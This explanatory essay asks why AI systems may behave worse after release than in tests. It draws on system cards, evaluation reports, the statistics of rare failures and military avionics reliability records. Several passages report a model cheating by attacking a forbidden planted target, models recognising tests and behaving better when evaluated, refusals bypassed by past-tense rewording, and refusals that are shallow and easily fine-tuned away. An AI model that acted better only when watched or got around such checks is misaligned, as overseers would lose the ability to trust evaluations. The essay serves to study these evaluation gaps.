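# Why AI systems may behave worse after release than in pre-release tests

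## What a test before release can and cannot establish

A language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes replies to what people type. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test each new model before releasing it to the public to learn how capable it is and how often it does something harmful, such as inventing a fact, explaining how to make a weapon, or taking an action nobody asked for. Companies and governments base important decisions about release partly on these tests, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

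The system people use after release often differs from the one the company tested. Other businesses train the model further, connect it to their own software and write their own instructions for it. The company updates it, and staff who are supposed to check its work stop checking. The model may then behave worse than people expected from the tests. The question is how often that happens, how much worse the model behaves, and why.

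### The terms, in one example

An online furniture shop that wants an assistant to answer its customers might pay a *developer* for access to a model instead of training its own. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and usually runs the *pre-release tests*, meaning any evaluation of the model's behaviour before the public or customers can use it. The shop is the *operator*, the business or person that runs the model in a product or workflow.

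The shop writes a *system prompt*, instructions that come before every customer's message ("be polite; offer refunds only within 30 days"). It might also *fine-tune* the model, which means training the finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, here a few thousand old customer chats. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned in training. If the shop lets the model use its software to look up orders and issue refunds over many steps, the model is working as an *agent*. The shop will also want *safeguards*, meaning any parts of the system or its operation that exist to prevent harm, such as the developer's training of the model to refuse bad requests, a filter that blocks abusive replies, or a rule that a member of staff approves each large refund.

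The *configuration* consists of the weights, instructions, tools, filters, the routing that determines which model answers which message, and serving settings such as how long the model may reason before it replies. The *tested configuration* is the one that produced the developer's safety results. The *deployed configuration* is the one a customer uses on a given day, and it may be different next month. *Conditions of use* are everything on the customers' side: who they are, what they want, what they type, how long their conversations last and how much is at stake. The shop's customers write about broken wardrobes and late deliveries. Some are furious, some write in Polish, and a few try to trick the assistant into giving them money.

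A test has to measure a defined kind of bad behaviour, such as granting a refund that the shop does not owe. The *misbehaviour rate* is the share of interactions in which that behaviour occurs.

### What the testers do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, describes tests that are fairly typical of current practice. Some use conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use and measure the share of Astra's replies that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. In others, an attacker, usually another AI model, tries to persuade Astra to drop its refusals, sometimes over many turns, changing tactics in response to Astra's replies. Simulated users also hold long conversations with Astra about self-harm. In mock workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, Astra carries out tasks with ambiguous instructions while OpenAI counts unauthorised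 purchases and data leaks. The test closest to real use simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. The company treats the results as a signal of internal risk, not a direct measure of safety outside the company, because internal and external work differ.

Outside groups also test models before release, and their schedules are short. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such test, which assessed biological risks in a later version of the model. SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated configurations on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

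### Why a result belongs to one configuration and one set of conditions

SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that differed in their safeguards. One of its benchmarks tests whether a model will help get dangerous DNA orders past the screening software that DNA manufacturers use. An early variant, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off, refused 2.1% of these requests, while the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the low figure, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the filters off. A refusal rate for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore applies only to the configuration tested.

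A page of instructions can affect a model's behavior as much as a filter can. In the mock workplaces, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol produced a harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. The same policy made little difference for Astra (3.4% against 3.0%). The effect of a configuration change therefore depends on the model, and an operator can't assume it will be the same for another one.

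Capability scores also depend on how the test is run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 63% with the standard one. OpenAI had also published a cybersecurity score of 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from an earlier 5.5%, and then explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score depends on the exact version of the model, the time and computing power it may use, the harness, and the grading method.

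Failure rates in tests can also differ from those in use because the conditions differ. OpenAI builds many of its tests around cases that earlier models got wrong, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its test for factual errors uses conversations in which users had already complained of one. A high failure rate on such conversations is a poor guide to how the model will do when someone asks the furniture shop when a sofa will arrive. OpenAI also runs many of the tests without its filters, to see how the model behaves without them. Both choices tend to make the failure rate higher in tests than in use, though other choices, such as keeping test conversations short and tidy, could make it lower.

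### Three meanings of "worse"

Suppose that in the developer's tests, the assistant gave customers refunds they weren't owed in one of every 1,000 conversations. The shop could still have three different grounds for complaining that the assistant behaves worse in use.

The rate of bad behavior might be higher after release than in tests, for example four per 1,000 instead of one. We can settle this fairly directly by comparing records from tests with records from use after release, if both count the same thing.

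The assistant might also do something bad that no tester was counting. For example, it might cancel other people's orders, which nobody looked for because the assistant had no access to the order system in the tests. The refund rate doesn't measure these cancellations and could even fall while they continue.

The rate could also stay at exactly one bad refund per 1,000 conversations after release. A tester running 3,000 trials would have seen about three bad refunds, but an assistant that holds 10 million conversations across thousands of shops would make about 10,000. Total harm rises because there are more conversations, even though each one is no more dangerous than before.

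### When the tests find nothing

Often the tests turn up no failures at all, and it is tempting to read that as a rate of zero. Let p be the true misbehaviour rate and n the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this clean result a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

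The rule is a standard tool in medicine, where a trial may find no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding from zero cases that a treatment does not cause the harm. It tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the harm, how many patients took part and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of a language model. If graders notice only half of the failures in the test conversations, the upper limit doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 cases. And if every test conversation lasted ten messages, the result applies only to conversations of that length.

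The 0.1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that people who use the rule to estimate how often unobserved side effects occur can end up with figures that are too high. If the assistant's true rate is one in a million, 10 million uses would produce about ten bad refunds, but a developer with only 3,000 clean trials could not tell whether to expect ten or 10,000. To be 95% confident of no more than one expected case in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses.

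Developers can avoid the expense of a much larger test by extrapolating from a smaller one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities in a sample grows predictably with the sample's size, and used this pattern to forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This also suggests some caution about failures that look new after release, since a few of them will be old ones that the tests were too small to catch.

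However, repeating the same test does not show how a model will behave in different situations. OpenAI gave Astra cyber-attack exercises that were close to unsolvable and left a tempting but forbidden target in the surrounding infrastructure, to see whether it would cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra attacked it in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, because the test involved two planted services during unusually hard challenges. A million more runs without an attack would lower the upper bound on Astra's attack rate in that exercise, but the furniture shop would learn almost nothing from them.

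### The use-to-test ratio

For the rate itself, the natural summary is the *use-to-test ratio*: the misbehaviour rate in use divided by the rate that the tests estimated. A ratio of 1 means the tests got it right, and anything above 1 means that the system does worse in use. To see where a ratio comes from, write r(c, u) for the true misbehaviour rate of configuration c under conditions of use u, and let

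- c₀ be the tested configuration, and u₀ the conditions that the testers set out to reproduce
- c₁ be the deployed configuration, and u₁ the real conditions
- e be the rate that the tests estimated.

Then

r(c₁, u₁) / e = [r(c₁, u₀) / r(c₀, u₀)] × [r(c₁, u₁) / r(c₁, u₀)] × [r(c₀, u₀) / e].

The brackets on the right give the effect of the changed configuration, the effect of the changed conditions and the test's error. The intermediate rates cancel, so the equation is exact as long as none of the rates it divides by is zero.

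In an invented example, the estimate from testing is that the assistant grants refunds customers aren't owed in 0.10% of conversations. The graders missed some cases, so the true rate for that configuration under those conditions is 0.13%, or 1.3 times the estimate. The shop's fine-tuning and new tools multiply that by 1.5, to 0.195%. Real customers push harder than the scripted ones did, which doubles the rate to 0.39%. None of the three effects is dramatic, but together they make failures 3.9 times as common as the shop expected (1.3 × 1.5 × 2). A factor can also be less than 1. If staff had to approve refunds and stopped three in four of the bad ones, the overall ratio would fall to just under 1.

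Test error deserves more attention than it usually gets. It can come from chance, graders' mistakes or faulty set-ups. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had misconfigured them. Between September 3 and 4, the hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) that OpenAI published for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, according to Forlini. OpenAI told her that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Another source of error is *test recognition*, a model's ability to tell that someone is evaluating it. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the developer will underestimate how often it misbehaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models more commonly distinguish test settings from real use than they used to.

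How the ratio splits between conditions and configuration can depend on which is changed first, because a new tool may be harmless with patient customers and harmful with angry ones. The product of the two factors stays the same. If the tests found no failures, e is zero and the ratio is undefined, which leaves only the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate.

Hardware engineers often record reliability as *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which is operating hours divided by the number of failures, the inverse of the failure rate. If the failure rate in service is 3.9 times the rate in tests, equipment runs about a quarter as long between failures as its tests indicated.

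### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting worse behaviour after release comes down to this:

1. A test result holds for the configuration and the conditions that the testers examined.
2. The configuration and the conditions that people actually meet are different.
3. The differences affect behaviour.
4. They tend to make it worse.

A test result holds for what the testers examined. SecureBio's refusal rates and OpenAI's approval policy are good evidence that differences in configuration can change behaviour a great deal. Many experts accept that there is a gap between tests and use. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the AI policy site of the OECD (an organisation of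 mostly wealthy countries), describes an emerging consensus across countries and among leading experts that the gap exists and needs closing.

Bengio and colleagues first point to flaws in the tests. Many are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and some models have seen the questions during training. Multiple-choice tests let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Even a sound test may fail to predict behaviour. In one study they cite, models fine-tuned to sound warm made many more errors than counterparts without that tuning, yet scored about the same on benchmarks. Testers also can't foresee every way a model can fail. For example, researchers have got past a model's refusals just by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

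*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) focuses more on what surrounds the model. A deployed system usually combines several models with data sources and other software, so a benchmark run on one model covers only part of it. Users change their habits in response to what the system does. Competition rewards companies that release quickly over those that test for longer. This is a position paper and measures none of these effects, but each corresponds to something an operator could check.

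None of this settles whether the differences tend to make behaviour worse. A test that predicts poorly can overstate or understate how well a system will behave after release. Much of the report's evidence also concerns usefulness, such as an agent whose code worked but needed a lot of human repair before anyone could use it. An assistant that is less useful than its scores suggest is not necessarily more harmful. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the safer configuration was the one with the approval policy, which users get by default. Testing the claim requires failure counts from before and after release, which engineers were collecting for military and aerospace electronics decades before language models existed.

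## How military and aerospace electronics performed in tests and in service

During the Second World War, vacuum tubes failed more often than any other part of an electronic system, and engineers began testing parts to find out how long they would last. The US armed forces have since bought radios, radars and aircraft computers partly on the basis of reliability figures produced before delivery, and maintenance crews have recorded how often the same equipment failed in service. These figures don't apply directly to language models, which don't wear out, but they show how much reliability in tests differed from reliability in service.

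These figures usually take the form of a mean time between failures (MTBF), and a single radio can have four different ones:

- the *handbook MTBF*, which an engineer calculates from the list of parts
- the *laboratory MTBF*, from a qualification test in which the radio runs in a test chamber
- the *operational-test MTBF*, from a trial in which typical users operate it in near-field conditions
- the *service MTBF*, from maintenance records after delivery.

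The contract may also set a required MTBF, which is only a target. The meaning of a gap depends on which two of these figures a study compares. A large gap between the handbook and service figures doesn't show that a test was misleading, because the handbook figure is calculated without testing the equipment. When a study compares test results with service results, the use-to-test ratio is the test MTBF divided by the service MTBF.

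### Predictions from a handbook

For decades, American contractors calculated handbook MTBFs with MIL-HDBK-217, a Pentagon guide to the failure rates of electronic parts. Peter, Das and Pecht, in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, explain the method and its history. Their paper is an appendix to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of why US defence systems so often fall short of their required reliability. An engineer looks up a base failure rate for each part and multiplies it by factors for the conditions. For one common type of transistor the formula is

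λp = λb × πT × πR × πS × πQ × πE,

where λb is the base rate and the other terms stand for temperature, power rating, voltage stress, quality and environment. Adding up the rates of all the parts gives the failure rate of the equipment, and the inverse of that is its MTBF. The 1965 edition had one rate for all integrated circuits, 0.4 failures per million hours. A box with 500 of them would therefore have 200 failures per million hours, or an MTBF of 5,000 hours.

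The calculation counts only failures caused by faulty parts. Peter and colleagues cite two surveys of electronic systems in which these made up only 22% and 16% of failures, while design, manufacturing, software and other causes accounted for the rest. Even if every rate in the handbook were correct, a system in which parts cause 22% of the failures would fail about 4.5 times as often as predicted. The method also treats each part's failure rate as constant, although parts with manufacturing defects tend to fail early and others fail more often as they age. The formulas also went out of date quickly. When engineers extended the formula for a small memory chip to one with 16 times the capacity, the predicted mean time between failures was 13 seconds.

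Peter, Das and Pecht favour a rival approach, which models the physical processes that make parts fail, and this may bias them against the handbook. But they quote one of its proponents, who wrote in 1990 that it "is not intended to predict field reliability". The US Army has told its buyers to keep the handbook out of their requests to suppliers, but 80% of respondents to a 2008 survey by a Navy centre still used it.

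The widest comparison of predictions with results is a study for the US Army by Jais, Werner and Das (2013), described by Peter and colleagues. It used predicted and demonstrated MTBFs from agencies across the Department of Defense, for systems ranging from communications devices to missile launchers. Predictions based purely on the handbook or its successors were between 1.2 and 218 times the demonstrated MTBF, and they were no use for ranking the systems. The demonstrated figures came from both tests and service, so we can't tell from this range how much of the shortfall appeared only in service.

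A 1987 test of candidate radios for the military's SINCGARS programme shows the same problem in more detail. It compares the mean times between failures (MTBFs) predicted from a handbook with those measured in the test, and includes no data from service.

| Vendor | Handbook MTBF (hours) | MTBF in the test (hours) | Handbook ÷ test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
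| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Three of the nine vendors (C, F and I) beat their predictions. Vendors D and E both predicted 2,000 hours, yet D's radio ran 12 times as long between failures as E's. A buyer who trusted the predictions would have preferred G and H to F, even though F's radio was the most reliable of the nine.

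Commercial aircraft electronics often did much better than predicted. Peter and colleagues list seven such items with MTBFs measured in service or in tests, and five of them exceeded the handbook's prediction. A yaw damper, which steadies an aircraft's side-to-side swing, had a predicted MTBF of 4,600 hours and a measured one of 55,993, about 12 times as long. An audio selector did worse than predicted, with a measured MTBF of 6,706 hours against a prediction of 12,400. Since the handbook can be wrong in either direction, a customer can't correct for it by dividing every prediction by the same number.

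George Bird and Ronald Herd compared handbook and service figures in *Avionics Design for Reliability* (1976), a lecture series on aircraft electronics from AGARD, NATO's aerospace research group. They examined six months of failure records from 1970 for 98 types of equipment on military aircraft. Contracts specified a required MTBF for 35 of these types. On average, those 35 reached about one-tenth of their handbook MTBF and one-sixth of the required one. The contracts did not require suppliers to demonstrate the required MTBF in a test.

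The same 35 types did more than twice as well as another military method, MIL-STD-756, had predicted. That method was based on in-flight failures of similar equipment in use in the late 1950s, so its predictions already included the effects of real maintenance and flying. They were too low because newer equipment had improved. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a forecast based on old service records may err on the safe side where a forecast based on parts does not.

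Bird and Herd blame much of the shortfall on equipment that leaves development too early. In their experience a new design may start at only a tenth of its handbook MTBF, and improves as engineers run it, find out why it fails and fix the causes. If M₁ is the MTBF at the start of testing and M₀ is the required one, the test time needed is given by

tᵐ = (1 − m) × M₀ / M₁,

where t is in multiples of the handbook MTBF and m measures how well the engineers find and fix faults. They work through a case with a handbook MTBF of 100 hours, a required MTBF of 80 and an initial one of 10. A very effective team (m = 0.5) needs 1,600 hours of testing. A less effective one (m = 0.3) needs 31,000 hours, or three and a half years for a single unit that never stops running. It is easy to see why a project with a deadline might deliver the equipment before then.

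### How poor equipment passes a qualification test

In a qualification test, engineers run the equipment for an agreed number of hours, count the failures, and accept the design if the count is within an agreed limit. The foreword to *MIL-HDBK-781*, a Pentagon handbook for such tests, tells managers to choose methods that will ensure the equipment reaches its contractual reliability in the field, which is difficult to do with a short test.

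Suppose the test lasts 1,000 hours and allows one failure. If the failure rate is constant, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Equipment with a true MTBF of M hours has 1,000/M failures on average. It passes if it has none or one, and the probability of that is

P(pass) = e^(−1000/M) × (1 + 1000/M).

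If the true MTBF is 500 hours, the average number of failures is two and the chance of passing is 3e⁻², or about 41%. If it is 1,000 hours, the chance of passing is 2e⁻¹, or about 74%. So if the customer needs 1,000 hours, this test accepts about two in five designs that have half the required MTBF and rejects about a quarter of those that just meet the requirement. Engineers call the chance of accepting poor equipment the *consumer's risk* and the chance of rejecting good equipment the *producer's risk*. Both terms appear in the later edition, *MIL-HDBK-781A*.

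Test results also overstate reliability when equipment passes by luck. Equipment with a true MTBF of 500 hours passes only if it fails at most once in 1,000 hours. If it passes, the test report shows an MTBF of at least 1,000 hours. In service it will fail about twice as often as the report indicated, even if neither the equipment nor its use has changed. If the supplier may try again after failing the test, this equipment has a 65% chance of passing within two attempts.

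A longer test helps. If it runs for 4,000 hours and allows five failures, equipment with a true MTBF of 1,000 hours passes 79% of the time, but equipment with a true MTBF of 500 hours, which should fail, still passes 19% of the time. One unit would have to run continuously for more than five months to complete the test.

Luck can't explain gaps that are much larger. Equipment with a true MTBF of 125 hours, an eighth of the MTBF the customer wanted, would pass the 1,000-hour test about 0.3% of the time. If a whole group of products has MTBFs around eight times as high in the laboratory as in service, something other than chance must be causing the difference.

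### Laboratory results against service records

GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found gaps nearly that large in the 1970s. In a letter to the Secretary of the Air Force, it compared the minimum MTBF that equipment had to demonstrate in a test with its MTBF in service. In the bombing and navigation system of the A-7D attack aircraft, the weapon delivery computer had a required minimum of 650 hours and averaged 95 in service. The figures were 500 and 175 hours for the air data computer, 250 and 48 for the Doppler radar, and 325 and 77 for the inertial measurement unit. All four had passed their tests, but in service they failed roughly three to seven times as often as the minimum allowed. The forward-looking radar had a minimum of 125 hours and averaged 20 in service, but it had never passed its test, so it isn't evidence of how well passing predicts reliability in service.

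A US Air Force programme then tested whether more realistic laboratory conditions would bring test results closer to those in service. Alan Burkhard, who managed the combined environments test group, reported the results in Air Force Wright Aeronautical Laboratories' *Proceedings of the DOD Combined Environment Reliability Test (CERT) Workshop* (1983). His colleagues chose six kinds of avionics that already had results from an older qualification test, MIL-STD-781B. They tested several units of each in a chamber that reproduced the missions of the aircraft carrying it, with temperature, humidity, vibration, altitude and input voltage changing together as they would in flight. The table compares the MTBF from each laboratory test with the MTBF over 12 months of service.

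| Equipment | Service (hours) | Older test (hours) | Realistic test (hours) | Older ÷ service | Realistic ÷ service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-164 radio | 44 | 1,000 | 87 | 23 | 2.0 |
| APX-76 friend-or-foe interrogator | 133 | 1,748 | 104 | 13 | 0.8 |
| ASN-90 inertial measurement unit | 156 | 1,885 | no countable failures | 12 | – |
| ARC-109 radio | 95 | 619 | 145 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| APX-101 friend-or-foe transponder | 225 | 762 | 504 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
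| ARN-84 navigation receiver | 170 | 670 | 160 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

On average, the MTBF in the older tests was about eight times as long as in service. Burkhard put the 90% confidence range for that ratio at 4.2 to 16.4. For the realistic tests the range was 0.94 to 2.2, and in two of the five cases with a usable figure the equipment did slightly better in service than in the chamber.

This is the best evidence here that realistic testing closes most of the gap between test and service results, but it covers only six products. The group chose them partly because they failed often in service, which made failures quicker to collect but also made the older tests look worse than they would for average equipment. The older results came from the products' initial testing, while the units in the realistic tests came from repair depots, so some of the improvement may be due to the hardware's age.

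The details of the simulated missions seem to have mattered too. In another version of the test, the group replaced each aircraft's own missions with standard profiles for jet aircraft. The ARC-109 then ran 696 hours between failures, about seven times its service figure, while the APX-101 ran 66 hours, less than a third of its service figure. The ratio of test to service figures now ranged more widely, from 0.17 to 7.1. Burkhard had too few products to find a statistical difference between the versions, but he thought the missions drawn from the actual aircraft gave more consistent results. Leaving out altitude made little difference.

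Hughes Aircraft, which analysed the same data for the Air Force, was more sceptical. It called the tests' ability to reproduce failure rates in service "marginal on mature equipment" and expected them to do worse on new designs, but still considered them the best technique available. Both sides agreed that the tests paid for themselves within a few years by exposing faults that engineers could fix before production.

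Equipment that passed laboratory tests did sometimes perform as required in service. Air Force logistics staff told GAO that with well-planned tests, service MTBFs averaged over many units could come within 20 to 30% of the specified level. They cited a study of the Navy's P-3C patrol aircraft, which found that where good test plans had been enforced, most equipment achieved its minimum MTBF in operation. Customers had also learned to discount the older test results. According to Burkhard, a user who needed an MTBF of 50 hours would ask for 500, which made the tests longer and the equipment more expensive.

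### What the laboratory left out

An earlier Air Force study had found that temperature, humidity, altitude and vibration caused just over half of avionics failures in service. The proportions varied widely between systems, and humidity alone caused 60% of one system's failures. Combinations of these stresses also matter. In a single flight, equipment may go from a hot runway to cold thin air and back while the vibration changes with every manoeuvre. In the realistic tests, Hughes found seven kinds of failure that traditional tests of the same products had never revealed. Burkhard suggested that the stresses had made each other worse, or that their order had mattered.

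The other half of the failures had little to do with the environment. GAO lists maintenance quality, mission type, user skill and how equipment connects with other equipment as causes. An Air Force official told the auditors that the tests did not ensure that components were compatible with other equipment, and that important test requirements were sometimes waived. Chamber tests don't reproduce rushed maintenance and usually don't include nearby equipment such as radar, so even a perfect simulation of the flight would miss the failures these cause.

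Burkhard estimated that about 54% of failures in service had causes that were absent from his tests. If the test chamber reproduced the other 46% at their true rate and added no failures of its own, the equipment would fail 46% as often there as in service, and its laboratory MTBF would be about 2.2 times its MTBF in service. That ratio is at the top of the range he found. The average for the five products was about 1.4, which suggests either that the chamber was somewhat harsher than real flying or that the 54% estimate was too high.

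### What counts as a failure

Some of the gap between laboratory and service results comes from how failures are counted. The inertial measurement unit in the realistic tests malfunctioned seven times in 705 hours, but each time the fault disappeared when technicians removed the unit from the chamber and checked it on a bench. Air Force records classed such cases as maintenance events, not failures, so by that count the unit had no failures and no calculable MTBF. Counting the seven malfunctions gives an MTBF of 101 hours. When two of Burkhard's colleagues had tried an early version of the method on a fighter radar, the laboratory and service figures agreed closely only after they used the same definition of failure for both.

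Reliability figures also depend on which failures and which operating hours are counted. *MIL-STD-785B* (1980), a Pentagon standard for reliability programmes, distinguishes *basic reliability*, which covers all failures over an item's whole operating life, from *mission reliability*, which covers only failures that matter to a mission. Suppose a radio breaks down ten times in 1,000 hours and two of the breakdowns end a mission. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is 100 hours if all breakdowns count and 500 hours if only the mission-ending ones do. If the supplier reports 500 hours and the maintenance crew reports 100, the radio appears to fail five times as often in service, even though it has not changed.

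When Jones and Pearson collected avionics data for the Air Force for *Relationship Between Manufacturing Yields and Field Failure Rates of Electronic Equipment* (1983), they found "exceedingly wide variations" in how government and industry calculated and interpreted mean time between failures (MTBF). The Air Force had changed its own definition during the period they were studying. RADC, the Air Force development centre that had maintained MIL-HDBK-217, also warned engineers that reliability measures take many forms, both among users and in contracts. By the end of the 1980s, the Air Force had a formula for converting the predicted MTBF of ground equipment into an operational MTBF. The software company PTC still includes the formula in its documentation.

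Counting rules can also make a product look better than it is during development. In the AGARD lectures, the engineering consultant W. T. Sumerlin examined the popular practice of plotting MTBF against test hours to show that a design was improving. If a team counts every trivial failure at the start and fewer later on, the plotted MTBF will rise. Sumerlin thought such a plot may reflect the team's skill in choosing the rules more than the quality of the equipment.

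### Developmental tests and operational tests

The US military also tests whole systems before it commits to full production. Engineers run *developmental tests* while they are still improving the design, and typical users then try the system in an *operational test*. Both happen before the system enters general service, so a difference between their results shows how performance changes when a test becomes more realistic.

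The National Research Council reproduces a comparison of 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. The analysts included a system only if both tests had used the same measure, some version of mean time between failures, and had taken place fairly close together. This excludes most of the bookkeeping differences that trouble the service records. The council doesn't give an average ratio, but it describes reliability in operational tests as "considerably lower" than in late developmental ones. It lists four likely causes:

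- Developmental tests use highly trained operators instead of typical ones.
- They leave out enemy systems and countermeasures.
- They follow a script, and the operators often know what will happen next.
- Some functions of the system exist only as computer models or simulations.

The council thinks the simulated functions may explain why problems between connected systems often first appear in operational tests. All four differences are in the conditions of use, not changes to the equipment, though the simulated functions also make the tested configuration incomplete.

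An average can also hide poor reliability in particular conditions. The reliability requirement is normally an average over the environments in which the military expects to use the system, and testers often report one pooled figure to match. The National Research Council warns against this when conditions make a large difference. A system that fails often in great heat and rarely at mild temperatures can pass on its average, and a unit that takes it to a desert will then see a much higher failure rate than the one reported. The council also says that mean time between failures is a reasonable measure only if the failure rate stays constant, and that it misleads when a system is getting better or worse.

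Military systems often miss their reliability requirements in operational tests. Of 52 systems that the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, evaluated for Congress between 2006 and 2011, half missed their reliability threshold, according to the National Research Council. The office judged 30% of the systems unsuitable for use in the field, but none was cancelled. The Pentagon estimated that the share of operational tests of major systems that met reliability requirements fell from 41% between 1985 and 1990 to 20% between 1996 and 2000. Frank Kendall, then acting head of Pentagon acquisition, blamed mid-1990s reforms that had abolished military standards and cut engineering staff.

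The totals depend on which systems one counts. The same report also gives a much lower figure, with 30% of 170 systems under DOT&E's purview since 1985 having failed to demonstrate their required reliability. All these figures compare operational test results with a requirement, so a failure may mean that an earlier test was too optimistic, that everyone already knew the system was unreliable, or that the requirement was never realistic.

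DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) describes a small drone for Army brigades that averaged 1.5 hours between failures serious enough to abort its operation, less than a tenth of the requirement. A brigade would have needed 129 spare drones to keep operating. Problems discovered late can also be expensive to fix. Seven years into production of the F-22A fighter, the Air Force needed an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and bring the aircraft up to its required reliability. GAO's *Weapon System Reliability* (2020) found that the major programmes selected for review still did not consistently follow key practices such as setting realistic reliability requirements.

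Operational tests can also overestimate reliability. They are short and use only a few units, so they rarely reveal metal fatigue, ageing or other faults that build up over time, such as the timing error that disabled a Patriot missile battery in 1991. The National Research Council expects some reliability problems to appear only after deployment, which is partly why it recommends that the Pentagon track equipment in service. The council gives no figures comparing MTBFs in service with those from operational tests.

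Use in service can also differ from what the designers assumed. Parts of the KC-46A, an Air Force refuelling aircraft that Boeing based on a civilian model, have been failing at high rates. According to Aviation Week's *Watchdog Report Details KC-135, KC-46 Readiness Issues*, officials told government auditors that the designers had assumed civilian patterns of use, but military crews use the aircraft more heavily, which shortens the life of critical parts. Under civilian use, one unit would run almost constantly, but the Air Force keeps turning it off and on.

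## Fine-tuning and compression after the safety tests

A business that adopts a language model may well retrain it before putting it into service. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning service. Each of those models has different weights from the one OpenAI tested.

OpenAI is now closing that service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Other companies still sell fine-tuning, including the start-up Thinking Machines Lab (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Some businesses train open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Lorica's *What I learned from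 companies training their own models* (2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters first tried commercial models and simple fine-tuning. The models got better at the tasks it trained them on and worse at other things.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. A fine-tuning example consists of a request x and the answer y that the operator wants. The training software repeats three steps:

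1. It calculates how probable the model finds each token of the wanted answer, and adds up the *loss*, −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).
2. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. It moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch of examples.

If the model gives the wanted token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.6 to the loss, compared with only 0.2 at a probability of 0.8. A small amount of data is enough to make a difference. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. Many operators use a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that modify the effect of the originals.

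Fine-tuning loss doesn't account for refusals unless the operator includes examples of them in the training data. Suppose a furniture shop trains its assistant on old chats in which staff answered every question. The weights that produce answers about wardrobes also help produce answers about explosives. A change that makes the model more willing to answer questions in general will lower the loss, and the loss won't rise if the model also refuses fewer dangerous requests.

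### Why refusals are easy to lose

Refusal may also depend on just the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Making its replies begin with "I cannot" cut that figure to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" cut it to 2.1%. A model can therefore look fairly safe just by learning how to start a reply.

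The team then compared the probabilities that the chat and base versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. The two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, probably because companies train models on safety examples in which the refusal starts at the first word. Hardly anyone writes an example that starts to explain how to build a bomb and then breaks off, so the model gets little practice at stopping partway.

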